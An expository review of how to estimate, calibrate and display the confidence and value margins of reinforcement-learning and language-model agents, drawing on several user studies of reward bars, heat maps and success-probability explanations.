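Once a tool turns a margin into a percentage, someone can check whether that percentage is right. The percentages are *calibrated* if, for example, the event in question happens for 80% of the decisions labelled 80%. The developer has to name that event first, such as "simulation confirms that the chosen route is the best" or "the parcel arrives within 20 minutes", because a softmax percentage doesn't specify one.

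To test calibration, the developer collects several hundred decisions, groups them by the percentage shown and counts how often the event happened in each group. The *expected calibration error* is the average difference between the stated and observed frequencies, weighted by group size. Suppose the tool showed 90% for 100 decisions, of which 70 were right, and 60% for another 100, of which 60 were right. The groups are the same size, so the error is the average of 0.2 and 0, or 0.1. A developer can also check margins by plotting them against the gaps measured in simulation.

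A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not help users tell likely successes from likely failures. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested a coding agent that solved 35.6% of its Python tasks. After recalibration, a confidence score based on the model's output probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.002. But the score hardly distinguished the tasks the agent solved from those it failed, so it was about as useful as showing 36% for every task. Its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

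The choice of calibration target also matters. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* adjusts an agent's predicted range of returns so that it should cover 90% of the training targets. Those targets combine the reward just received with the agent's own estimate of future rewards, so fewer than 90% of real returns may fall inside the range. Even if the range covers 90% on average across all states, it may cover less in a particular state.

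### Success probabilities computed from Q-values

Some tools convert Q-values straight into a "probability of success" without counting any successes. Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, did this for a simulated drone that searches for a mailbox in a 40-metre square, moving one metre at a time. Their formula is

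P = (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1)

Here σ accounts for chance in the environment, R is the maximum reward, and the formula limits results to between 0 and 1. The formula uses the logarithm of Q/R because discounting shrinks a final reward at every step, so the logarithm indicates how far away the goal is. The factor ½ and the added 1 only move the results into a range that looks plausible for probabilities.

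The logarithm does not work for negative Q-values, and some of the drone's Q-values were negative. Schroeter and colleagues therefore rescale the values in each state before taking the logarithm, so that the lowest value observed in that state becomes roughly 0 and the highest roughly R. After rescaling, the drone's move to the left in one corner of the square gets 97% and its move to the right gets 88%.

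Like the range-scaled margin, this rescaling discards information about how good the options are. With σ at zero, it converts the four routes' current Q-values in state B to about 100%, 85%, 70% and 0%. In state C, the second-best route gets 91% and the worst gets 0%, although all four routes are nearly equal.

Schroeter and colleagues admit in their conclusion that an agent that failed to learn its task may still show high success probabilities. The percentages come from the agent's own Q-values, so users cannot tell from them whether those values are wrong. The researchers checked whether the percentages favoured the directions they expected, but did not compare them with how often the drone found the mailbox. In a second version of the task, new mailboxes keep appearing and the search never ends, so it is unclear what "success" means. The study had no human participants. A builder who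 wants to show a success rate can run the finished agent from the same corner 100 times and count how often it succeeds.

### Tracing uncertainty to what the agent sees

Even a reliable estimate of outcome uncertainty doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. *EXPOSURE* divides the variance of the return into a part due to hidden information and a part due to the environment, and identifies which features of the agent's observation reduce each part.

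The lifting bridge shows how the division works. As before, the bridge gives the robot's return a variance of 16. Suppose that traffic adds a variance of 1 whether the bridge is up or down, and that the harbour timetable shows exactly when it will be up. Without the timetable, the total variance is 17. The law of total variance splits it as follows:

total variance = variance of the Q-value over the possible full observations + average variance that remains under full observation

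In this example, the total of 17 is made up of an *observational* part of 16, which disappears once the robot sees the timetable, and an *inherent* part of 1, which remains.

In a board game, the features are the cells. A single neural network takes a board with some cells hidden and computes a belief, a probability distribution over an internal description of the board. It uses this belief to fill in the hidden cells many times and predicts a Q-value for each completed board. The variance of those Q-values is the observational part. The network also predicts the variance of the return directly, and the average of that prediction is the inherent part.

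The last step is to credit each cell with its *Shapley value*, which is the average amount that revealing the cell reduces the uncertainty, across every order in which the cells could be revealed. This requires a prediction for every combination of visible and hidden cells, of which there are 512 for tic-tac-toe and 65,536 for Minesweeper on a 4×4 board.

Belief entropy, a third quantity, reflects how many ways of filling in the hidden cells remain plausible. Unlike the observational variance, it counts differences that do not affect the return. If something blocks the robot's view of a parked van, uncertainty about the van's colour adds to the entropy but does not change the expected journey time.

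The observational part and the belief entropy are both zero when the agent sees its full observation, which is their main limitation as a certainty cue. During a real decision, they describe how much the agent would lose without a feature, not how much doubt it has now. Facts the agent never observes, such as the positions of the mines in Minesweeper, count towards the inherent part.

Both games are small enough to compute exact Shapley values by exhaustive search and compare the estimates with them. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the rank correlation between the estimated and exact values was 0.64 for the observational part, 0.69 for the inherent part and 0.76 for belief entropy. Against a strong opponent that occasionally moved at random, the correlations were 0.42, 0.85 and 0.56, in the same order. In Minesweeper, they were 0.82 for the inherent part and 0.59 for belief entropy.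 *EXPOSURE* did better than two comparison methods on both parts of the variance, and neither method can explain belief entropy. Its agent also won 75.5% of its Minesweeper games, compared with 49.5% for a comparison agent and 87.9% for perfect play.

These correlations measure whether the explanation matches the agent, and the agent may be wrong. The "exact" values for the two parts of the variance use each agent's own predictions for the full board, so an agent with a poor estimate of the variance could still score well. The paper acknowledges that agreement in rank does not establish calibration and that the method leaves out uncertainty in the estimates. It reports no test with users, so we do not know whether people would understand three separate maps of uncertainty on one board.

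### Confidence in language-model agents

A language-model agent that searches the web or writes code has no Q-value for each action, so a tool can't estimate its certainty by subtracting one action's Q-value from another's. Developers usually ask the model to state its confidence as a number with each action, or they read the probabilities of the tokens it produces.

The number also tends to have a different meaning. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence at a step as the probability that the whole task will succeed, because several actions may be correct at that step. In reinforcement learning, this is the value of a state when success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. The user can see from it how well the task is going, but not whether the agent's choice of action was clear or nearly tied, since either could come with a score of 90%.

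Several studies from 2026 found these numbers too high. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of success before starting command-line tasks, and the estimates exceeded the true success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) asked GPT-5.1 for its confidence in each action on five sets of shopping, household and website tasks. Its confidence exceeded its success rate on all five, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66.

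An inflated number can still be useful if it is lower on the tasks that fail. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested this with five models on three sets of difficult research questions. At the end of a task, stated confidence separated successes from failures well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60. Mean confidence at that point was 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded.

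Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. On one set of questions, the agent dropped one line of search for another in 87% of runs, so its earlier confidence referred to a path it later abandoned. Coding agents changed course less often, perhaps because their commands alter files and are harder to undo. For three models on command-line tasks, the AUROC halfway through a run was between 0.66 and 0.78. Confidence in an intermediate step may therefore be worth showing only for some tasks.

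Token probabilities did no better in the tests by Mammen and colleagues. Their AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 across three small coding models and three types of task. A classifier that used the model's internal activations from the moments when it chose an action reached 0.65 to 0.84, but it needs access to those activations and past runs with known results.

For navigation, Wang and colleagues tested the closest equivalent of a margin, the difference between the probabilities of the top two actions. In 100 failed runs, they compared the stretch where the agent first left the correct route with the matching stretch of an expert's route. In all three models, the margin was similar on both, as was the entropy. These models had learned to navigate from images and instructions, and their probabilities are not estimates of reward, so the result does not carry over to margins between Q-values.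 It does mean that a builder should test such a margin before presenting it as a warning of failure.

Such a test can also mislead when tasks are long. Matsnev multiplied the confidence of all the steps in a run to get one score, which predicted failure on household tasks very well, with an AUROC of at least 0.90. Replacing the confidence values with random numbers worked about equally well (0.92 to 0.94). The score mostly measured the length of the run, and longer runs were more likely to fail.

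Language-model agents can also be uncertain about what the user wants. A request for "a shirt" with no size or colour leaves the agent unsure even if it knows the shop perfectly. Matsnev had the models report this doubt separately from their confidence in the action, and ask for clarification when the doubt was high. The test used household tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions, and a combined measure scored the models on asking when necessary and not asking otherwise. Averaged across five models, the score was 73% higher than with a single confidence score.

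## Choosing a visual display

Once a builder has checked the margin, they must choose how to display it to users. The same two values can look identical in one display and far apart in another. The display also determines what else users can see, such as how good the options are or which kinds of reward favour each one. Researchers have tested several displays of agents' values with users, but they rarely asked those users how close a choice was.

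### One bar per action

The simplest display gives each action a bar whose height is its Q-value. In state A, the two best routes are worth 10.0 and 9.8. On an axis that starts at zero, the second bar is 98% as tall as the first, so the two look equal. If the tool draws only these two routes and starts the axis at 9.7 to save space, the bars are 0.3 and 0.1 units tall, and the best route looks three times as good as the second. The table gives the height of the second-best bar as a share of the best one.

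| State | Axis from 0 | Axis from 9.7 | Axis from 0, with 100 points more for a delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 33% | 99.8% |
| B | 60% | No bar | 96% |
| C | 99% | 67% | 99.9% |

Starting the bars at zero gives a fair impression of all three states here, but only because of how the designers set the reward. If they had given the robot 120 points for a delivery instead of 20, every Q-value would be 100 higher, and the two best routes in B would have bars of 110 and 106. The second route would still take four minutes longer, but the bars would look nearly equal. If the designers had given no points for a delivery and only subtracted points for time, the Q-values in A would be −10, −10.2, −16 and −18. The bars would hang below the axis, and the worst route would have the longest bar.

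Charting software often fits the axis to the data, which causes the same problem as the range-scaled margin. With all four routes plotted, the six-second difference in C would take up a third of the chart's height, while the 12-second difference in A would be barely visible.

A better way to show how close the actions are is to chart what each would lose compared with the best one. For the robot, this is extra time on the road: 0, 0.2, 6 and 8 minutes in state A, 0, 4, 6 and 8 in B, and 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in C. Zero always marks the best route, and changing the reward for deliveries would not change the chart. On a 400-pixel axis that covers 8 minutes in every state, the second-best route is 10 pixels from the best in A, 200 in B and 5 in C.

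One bad option, such as the flight of steps with a Q-value of −90, would squeeze the others together on the chart, so the tool should cut the axis at a fixed limit and mark anything beyond it with an arrow. The chart also doesn't show how good the best route is, but a line of text can ("best route: 10 minutes").

### Splitting each bar by kind of reward

A single bar gives no reason for its height. *Reward decomposition* splits a Q-value into one part for each kind of reward, and the parts add up to the whole:

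Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c indexes the kinds of reward. At every training step, the agent receives a separate reward of each kind and updates its estimate for that kind. It still chooses the action with the highest total estimate.

Suppose the robot's designers had also charged it for driving through crowds. The two best routes in A might then break down like this:

| Route | Delivery | Time | Crowds | Total |
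|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 20 | −9.0 | −1.0 | 10.0 |
| Second | 20 | −6.2 | −4.0 | 9.8 |

The two routes have nearly equal totals, but the second is 2.8 minutes faster and runs through thicker crowds, so an operator who knows that a school is about to let out has a reason to prefer the first. If the routes were lanes of the same street, their reward components would match too, and the operator would have nothing to decide. Reward bars can therefore show whether a near tie involves a trade-off, which the margin between the totals cannot.

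Reward bars are a poor way to show the near tie itself. A user would have to add up three bars for each route, some positive and some negative, and then compare the sums. The bars make the differences of 2.8 and 3.0 easy to see but do not show the net difference of 0.2. The display also needs a total for each action, preferably drawn as the amount by which it falls short of the best action's total.

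### An experiment with reward bars

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives the full account of an experiment run in 2018 and first reported in 2019. The 124 participants came from a university, but none studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent's tank had to attack something in one of the four quarters of a map. The agent gained points for harming enemies and lost points for harm to its own side. It had learned six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and destruction of friendly forts, so a bar chart covering all four possible targets could need 24 bars, plus totals.

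One group of participants saw only the game and the score. A second group also saw reward bars, and a third also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the objects that most affect the agent's values. A fourth group saw both. At each decision, participants saw the game map alone, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and explained their guess. They then saw the agent's action and the explanation for it. After the last decision, they described in their own words how the agent made its choices.

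The researchers scored these descriptions to measure each person's *mental model*, or understanding of how the agent worked. Each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, was worth 25%, with small bonuses and deductions for finer points. The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = 0.005), by about 23 percentage points as inferred from the published variance figures. Neither explanation alone produced a significant gain over none. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars, with or without maps, scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

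The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent's valuations. The trained agent never seemed to attack its own side if it had an alternative, yet its bars for damage to friendly forts were often strongly negative even for attacks on enemies. This happened because the agent learned its Q-values during training, when it sometimes chose targets at random and hit its own side. The random choices stopped after training, but the Q-values still included the expected penalties. Only eight participants noticed that the agent overestimated these penalties, and all eight had seen reward bars.

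A flaw like this may or may not distort the margin. If the robot wrongly predicted five points of penalties on every route, the two best Q-values in A would fall to 5.0 and 4.8, and the margin would still be 0.2. If it made this error only on the second route, the margin would be 5.2. A user who saw only the totals would have no reason to suspect either error, but reward bars would show a large penalty that a knowledgeable user could question.

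More explanation did not always help people predict the agent. At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none was the most accurate. At decision 6, one participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's own health, the side each object was on and the enemies' health, and chose a different target. At decisions 10 and 12, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group beat the 25% expected from guessing.

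Reward bars seemed to help at the three decisions that involved enemy tanks. The agent ignored a tank unless it was the only enemy, and both groups with reward bars predicted this better than both without them. The researchers found no sign that any group's predictions improved over the session.

The explanations also took time. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. At every decision, showing both explanations added more time than the reward bars alone and the saliency maps alone added together. Anderson and colleagues counted 17 times when someone who saw both ran out of time, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined. Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also reported higher mental demand than those who saw only the maps.

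These results don't show whether people can tell from reward bars how close the agent's top two targets were in value. Participants predicted each decision before seeing its bars, so their accuracy depended on what they had learned about the agent's habits from earlier decisions. Nobody asked them how close the second-best target had come. A prediction earned one point if it matched the agent's choice and nothing otherwise, even if the agent valued the two targets almost equally. Scoring predictions by how much less the agent valued the predicted target than the one it chose would have treated such a guess as nearly right.

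### Scores in order, on the board and over time

A user can compare bars one by one when there are two or four actions, but the arrangement matters more when there are 36. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) designed three arrangements for agents that play a larger version of noughts and crosses, where the aim is to get four in a row on a board of 36 squares. For each square, the agent predicts its chances of winning and losing if it moves there. The square's score is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so it lies between −1 and 1.

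**Scores from best to worst.** This display puts the 36 scores in descending order from left to right. It is the best of the three for showing closeness, because the margin is the drop from the first mark to the second. The number of marks before the first large drop is the number of nearly tied actions. State A would have two marks at the top and then a drop, B would drop right after the first mark, and C would be almost flat.

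The marks are sorted by score, so their positions don't show which actions they represent, and users have to point at a mark to find its square on the board. The display also includes illegal moves, which a well-trained agent scores very low. A steep fall at the right-hand end may therefore mean only that some squares are occupied.

The **scores on the board** display puts a small chart in each square, showing that square's score at every decision so far. A user can see where the high-scoring moves are and how the score of any one square has changed. Judging how close the top two current scores are takes work, because the user has to find them among 36 charts.

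**Scores over time.** Each decision adds a column with a small rectangle for every square, placed at the height of that square's score. The chosen square's rectangle is in the agent's colour and the others are grey. The display makes it easy to see when a game turned. Its weakness is that rectangles with similar scores overlap, which can make it hard to tell two nearly tied moves from five.

In all three displays, the chosen square may not have the highest score. These agents sample their moves from a softmax with a temperature of 0.1, so they choose a square that scores 0.1 below the best about 37% as often as the best one. A user who expects the agent to always choose the highest-scoring square could mistake this randomness for an error in the display.

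Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the displays with ten people. They made five weaker agents by adding random noise to one layer of a trained network, and asked each participant to rank these and the original from best to worst. Participants had up to two hours, chose which agents should play each other, and could switch between displays while they thought aloud. The true ranking came from a tournament in which each agent played 5,000 games.

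Two of the ten participants ranked all six agents correctly. Across the group, 29 of the 60 placements were right, compared with an average of 10 for random orderings, and 23 of the 31 wrong placements were off by one rank. Seven people placed the best agent correctly and seven the worst, but only three did so for each of the middle two. Those two were very close in strength, with the better one winning 526 of their 1,000 games.

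The displays may have contributed little to this success. Participants also saw who won each game, and the study had no comparison group without the displays. Four people watched many games quickly and placed an average of 4.25 agents correctly, while five who studied fewer games in detail averaged 2. Both perfect rankings came from the group that watched quickly, whose members often answered "nothing" when the researchers asked what in the explanation had helped them.

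The comments are more useful to a designer than the rankings. No display suited everyone. One participant used the timeline almost exclusively because it resembled the win-probability charts in sports coverage, and another refused to use the board of small charts because it looked too busy. People complained about the overlapping grey marks on the timeline. One person at first thought a steep slope in the sorted display meant a good agent, but changed their mind after watching the slopes change over several moves. A steep slope at the top end means that the agent had a clear choice, which can also be true of a bad agent.

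Dodge and colleagues noted that this variety of preferences matched the earlier findings on reward bars and saliency maps, although the game and displays differed. The two studies share several researchers, so the match is not fully independent confirmation. Dodge and colleagues also called the earlier prediction results very noisy, which was one reason they switched to a ranking task.

### Colours and heat maps

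Colour takes less room than bars, so a tool can show many states at once. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes PolicyExplainer, an interface that uses colour in this way for people without training in reinforcement learning. Each state has a row of rectangles, one per action, each coloured according to its Q-value. A border marks the chosen action, and pointing at a rectangle shows the exact value. The user can also drag from the chosen action to another to ask why the agent did not take the second one. PolicyExplainer then shows a diagram of the conditions under which the agent takes each of the two.

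Small differences are hard to see in colour. If one scale covers values from 0 to 10, the two best routes in A differ by 2% of the scale, and few people would notice. If the scale were fitted to each state instead, the four routes in C would range from the darkest shade to the lightest, although they differ by 18 seconds at most. Large rewards make small differences even harder to see on a shared scale. In one of PolicyExplainer's examples, a robot earns 350 points for each box it delivers and another 500 for finishing, but loses only one point per step. On a single scale for the whole task, a wasted step would be invisible.

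In another example, Mishra and colleagues describe an imaginary user who sees a near tie between a taxi's actions on a small grid. The passenger is to the south, but by pointing at the rectangles the user finds that driving south is only barely better than driving north or east. The margin is small because the taxi could come back after a wrong turn. Without knowing this, the user might have taken the small margin as a sign that the agent hardly knew where the passenger was.

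Ten graduate students in computer science compared PolicyExplainer with an interface that gave explanations as text. Eight gave PolicyExplainer's explanations the highest rating on a seven-point scale for being easy to understand, and two gave the next highest. The text version scored much lower, but it produced long lists of conditions that several students gave up reading, so the comparison favours the diagrams. The ratings cover only the diagrams of conditions, not the coloured rectangles.

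Four students said they found the Q-values intuitive. One explained that two moves had equal values because they took the same number of steps, and that another move's value was slightly lower because it wasted a step. This student was new to the subject and interpreted the close values correctly, but the researchers did not test how often participants did so. Three HIV researchers later reviewed the tool with an example about drug treatment, and one asked for confidence values instead of Q-values. A builder who gets this request should first find out what the person wants to be confident about.

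Saliency maps, the other common use of colour, instead show the user what a Q-value depends on. In the strategy game, Anderson and colleagues changed one property of one object at a time, for instance by removing a tank or by raising and lowering an object's health by 30%. They measured how much each part of the Q-value changed and showed larger changes in brighter colours. Of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps.

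An object's brightness on a map doesn't show how close the decision was. Removing a parked van from the robot's view might raise the values of its two best routes by the same amount, which would make the van bright on both routes' maps but leave the margin between them unchanged. To map the choice itself, a builder could measure how much removing each object changes that margin. The map would then highlight whatever could reverse the decision, but it would still need a separate cue for how close the decision was.

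### Percentages on candidate actions

A percentage beside each action is compact, and users do not need to learn how to read a chart. At a temperature of 1, the two best routes would be labelled 55% and 45% in A and 98% and 2% in B, so the near tie in A is obvious. But the labels do not show how bad a wrong choice would be, and users may mistake 55% for the chance that the route is right.

*AI2T* (Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger, 2024) puts percentages on proposed actions in a tool for creating tutoring software. A teacher shows the agent how to solve a few arithmetic problems, then marks its attempts at others as right or wrong. The agent does not learn from rewards and has no Q-values. It keeps track of many possible rules that fit the teacher's examples, and its certainty score depends on how far those rules agree. The score ranges from −100%, when the rules agree that the action is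 wrong, to 100%, when they agree that it is correct.

These scores therefore measure uncertainty in the agent's estimates, as disagreement between networks in an ensemble does. They give little indication of how close the choice between actions was, since several actions can be correct at the same step. When the agent had to add 1/9 and 1/3, it gave 49% to a wrong action and 66% to the right one. The scores do not have to add up to 100%, so a user who read them as a split between rival options would misunderstand them. Actions with high scores can also be wrong, and one of the researchers' screenshots shows two incorrect actions with scores of 97%. In simulations, actions that scored at least 90% were correct 93% of the time in column addition and 96% of the time in fraction problems.

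The user tests suggest that poorly placed scores can go unnoticed. In each of two studies, ten people trained the agent until they believed it would make no more mistakes. The researchers deliberately did not point out the scores. In the first study, the scores appeared only as small labels on a diagram of solution steps. No participant mentioned them, and those the researchers asked had not noticed them.

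For the second study, the researchers also put the scores in a panel, next to the buttons for marking each action as right or wrong. Half of the ten users still missed them. Four of the five who noticed them used them to decide when to stop training, and three of those four produced agents without errors in both types of problem, compared with two of the other six users. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, and the users who noticed the scores may have been more careful. More users noticed the scores than in the first study, but this is hard to attribute to the new panel alone, because the researchers also changed several other parts of the tool and only in the second study asked every user about the scores.

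### Drawing doubt and chance

All of these displays can make a guess look as reliable as a well-tested value. The usual remedy is to draw a range around each bar, but this can mislead when the user is comparing actions. With the ensemble of five networks, the two best routes in A would have long, overlapping ranges, suggesting great doubt about which route was better and by how much, even though every network gives the two routes nearly equal values.

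The tool should therefore plot the difference, with one dot for each network. In A, the five dots would cluster between 0.1 and 0.3 minutes. In B, they would lie at 9, 7, 4, 1 and −1, and the user could see that one of the five networks ranks the other route higher, which a single bar showing the mean of 4.0 would hide.

Dots can also show outcome uncertainty. For the lifting bridge, each of ten dots could stand for one trip in ten, with eight dots at 6 minutes and two at 16. The label has to make clear what a dot represents, because the same picture could mean that the networks disagree or that the journey depends on luck.

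Most evidence for such displays comes from other tasks. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) cites experiments by Kay and colleagues in which dot plots of this kind improved people's perception of probabilities and helped them make decisions. It also mentions animated displays that show one possible outcome after another. For the bridge, such an animation would show mostly 6-minute trips and occasionally a 16-minute one. Neither the dot-plot experiments nor the animated displays mentioned in the paper concern the values of an agent's actions.

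Wang, Zhang and Lim studied predictions made from measurements, such as a quality score for a wine. Each measurement had a bar that showed how far it raised or lowered the score. In one version, they added an outline to each bar that was wider where the true value was more likely to lie. Participants understood the system better with the outlines but took longer and did not make better decisions. People who were comfortable with uncertainty made decisions closer to the system's when they saw the uncertainty. Another version, which gave uncertain measurements less weight in the explanation, did improve decisions. The uncertainty in this study came from measurement errors, so the results may not hold for uncertainty about an agent's value estimates.

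They also cite work by Lim and Dey, who found that displaying high uncertainty lowered people's trust even when the system behaved correctly. This is a particular risk when two actions are nearly tied. At the market square, a pale colour or a label of 51% could make an operator doubt a robot that is working correctly. The message "Both routes take about 8 minutes" would avoid the problem.

Because extra detail takes time to read, Anderson and colleagues recommend giving explanations on demand. For the robot, the opening view could be the chart of extra minutes, with the reward bars and dots one click away. But details that can change what a user should do should not be hidden behind a click, since the people who missed AI2T's scores would probably not have clicked to find them. When the networks disagree about the best route, as in B, the tool should show the disagreement from the start.

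## Putting certainty into words

When a delivery robot reports to its operator by phone or in a log, the operator gets a sentence instead of a chart. A sentence has room for only one or two figures, so the builder has to choose which to give and what to call them. Q-values are a poor choice because few users know what a value of −0.181 means. One group of researchers has therefore tried replacing them with a probability of success.

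### Three ways to get a success probability

*Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) describes three methods. In the simplest, the program stores every action the robot takes during training and, if the run reaches the goal, credits each of those actions with a success. An action's probability of success in a given state is its number of successes divided by the number of times the robot took it there. The counts include early runs, when the robot had learned little of the task, so the probability can understate what the robot can do later. Storing the runs also takes more memory as training continues.

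The second method needs only one running estimate for each state and action, which the program updates after every step, much like a Q-value:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

Here φ is 1 if the step completed the task and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α sets how far one step moves the estimate. If α is 0.3 and an action estimated at 80% leads to one estimated at 90%, the first estimate rises to 83%. The update has no discount factor, so a late success counts as much as an early one.

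The third method applies a logarithmic formula to the Q-value. This formula can produce high percentages for an agent that has not learned its task. Schroeter and colleagues later adapted it for their drone.

In a test with three actions, the root-mean-square difference from the counts was 8 to 10 percentage points for the formula and about 10 to 13 for the running estimates. Much of this may come from early training, when all the figures were changing quickly. Even so, differences this large are a reason not to read much into a lead of two or three points.

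### When every action has a 90% chance

That test took place in a simulated building with six rooms. The robot starts in the first room and has to reach a table in the last one by either of two symmetric paths. In the rooms between, a wrong door leads out of the building and ends the run. From the first room, the robot can go left, go right or stay.

After 50 training runs, the counts gave a probability of success of 70% for going right, 64% for staying and 48% for going left. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the robot could then explain that it went right because that had the highest probability of success. After 300 runs, all three actions had similar probabilities, close to 90%. Staying presumably did as well as moving because the robot could still leave the room at the next step.

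The same explanation would still be true after 300 runs if going right were ahead by a tenth of a point. A user who hears "I went right because it has a 90% probability of success" can't tell that the other two actions are also at about 90%, and may well assume that they are worse. The template that Schroeter and colleagues propose, in essence "I chose X over Y because X has success probability P", makes this assumption even more natural because it mentions the other action without giving its probability. In one corner of the drone's square, flying forward had a success probability of about 97% and flying left about 95%, but a user given this template would hear only the 97%.

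Giving both figures would not have helped after 50 runs. The two paths are symmetric, so the 22-point lead for going right reflected which path the robot happened to explore. In a second version of the task, where moves did not always have the intended result, going left was 18 points ahead after 50 runs, and Cruz and colleagues attribute this to exploration too. An honest explanation at that stage would have had to include how little the robot had learned.

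A success probability also measures only success. All four of the delivery robot's routes get the parcel to the door, so each would score about 100% in both state A and state B, even though the best route in B is four minutes faster than the next. The builder could define success as arriving within 12 minutes. If journey times do not vary, the two best routes in A, at 10 minutes and 10 minutes 12 seconds, would then both score 100%. In B, the best would score 100% and the second, at 14 minutes, would score 0%. With a 15-minute limit, however, the two best routes in B would also both score 100%.

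### The user trial of 2022

In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate sentences with Q-values and sentences with success probabilities. They recruited 228 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of 183 after excluding those who finished in under five minutes.

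Each participant judged eight robot actions: two on a grid-shaped island, two in the simulated building, two by a robot arm that sorts objects, and two by a real robot in a copy of the building. For each action, they saw the situation before and after, a question to the robot and its answer. The survey software chose at random whether the answer used Q-values or success probabilities. For instance, the robot explained a move east on the island by giving either its Q-value, −0.411, or its probability of reaching the goal, 65.6%. Participants rated each answer from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful).

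Four of the questions asked why the robot had done something, and the answer gave one figure. The other four asked why it had not done something else, and the answer gave figures for both actions. Researchers call this second kind of explanation *counterfactual*. The table shows the mean ratings from the 84 people who rated their machine-learning expertise 0 to 2 out of 10 and the 22 who rated it 8 to 10.

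| Answer | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value, one action | 1.38 | 7.41 |
| Q-values, both actions | 2.50 | 7.26 |
| Success probability, one action | 7.25 | 8.58 |
| Success probabilities, both actions | 7.88 | 8.15 |

Overall, non-experts rated the Q-value sentences 1.94 and the success-probability sentences 7.56. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, although the published significance tests only compare the ratings with the midpoint of 5. The two versions sometimes contained the same information, so participants were responding to the more familiar unit, percentages. For example, the 89.7% in one answer is what the formula gives for the Q-value of 0.621 in the other version.

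The evidence that non-experts prefer counterfactual answers is much weaker. The difference was only 0.63 points for success probabilities, and the two kinds of answer explained different actions. In two of the four counterfactual answers, the alternative had a 0% chance of success, which makes any explanation look convincing. Experts slightly preferred the answers that weren't counterfactual.

None of these ratings show that people understood the explanations. Two of the single-figure answers justified actions that were not the best available. The robot arm moved right with a 55.1% chance of success, although grabbing an object from the same position had a 60.8% chance. The simulated robot went right with an 89.7% chance of success, although going left from the same starting point had a 95.8% chance. Participants as a whole still rated both success-probability sentences well above the midpoint.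 The rating scale could not reveal whether some of them concluded that the robot had made the best choice.

The closest two figures in any one answer were 95.8% and 89.7%, and none of the questions was about how close the choice was. Cruz and colleagues mention testing comprehension as future work. No later study appears to have repeated the trial.

### How people use a success rate

A more recent study, *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026), did compare people's expectations with what a robot then did. It recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each judged 16 tasks for robot arms, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator. For half of the tasks, participants saw an estimated success rate, such as "1/5 times, or 20% of the time". For every task, they reported how confident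 they were that the robot would succeed, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The software chose which outcome to show according to the robot's real success rate.

Participants were more confident when the estimated success rate was higher. The study tested four kinds of information, including descriptions of likely failures, but only the estimated rate significantly improved predictions. Participants who saw it predicted correctly 61.9% of the time. The average success rate was about 66%, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. However, the scoring was harsh, because the researchers inferred predictions from the confidence ratings and counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure.

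When participants were most confident, the average estimated rate was only about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues take this as a possible sign that people's expectations do not match the rates. The study covered whole tasks rather than choices between actions, but if 76% is enough to make people very confident, users will probably read a 90% shown on its own as a strong recommendation, even when another action also has 90%.

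### Raw values in a prediction task

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022, revised 2025), Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict what an agent will do. Their method trains an extra network for each kind of reward to learn how strongly that reward influences each state and action. When a user asks why the agent went up instead of down, the program simulates both paths and averages each network's output along each path. It then describes in words how the paths differ, but not by how much. For example, it can explain that the lower path passes dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer". It can leave out any reward that influences both paths similarly.

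The 81 participants watched an agent cross a room to a green square, with coloured shapes in the way, some of them dangerous. In each of three rounds, they predicted whether the agent would go up or down, then saw the answer. Along with the answer, one group saw the explanation in words, a second saw the average Q-value along each path, such as 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down, and a third saw a heat map of the agent's values. The fourth group saw only the answer. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, and scored only the other two.

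| Explanation | Both predictions right | Found it useful | Understandability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In words | 18 of 21 | 81% | 4.38 |
| Average Q-values | 14 of 21 | 48% | 3.28 |
| Heat map | 12 of 19 | 32% | 3.0 |
| Answer only | 11 of 20 | – | – |

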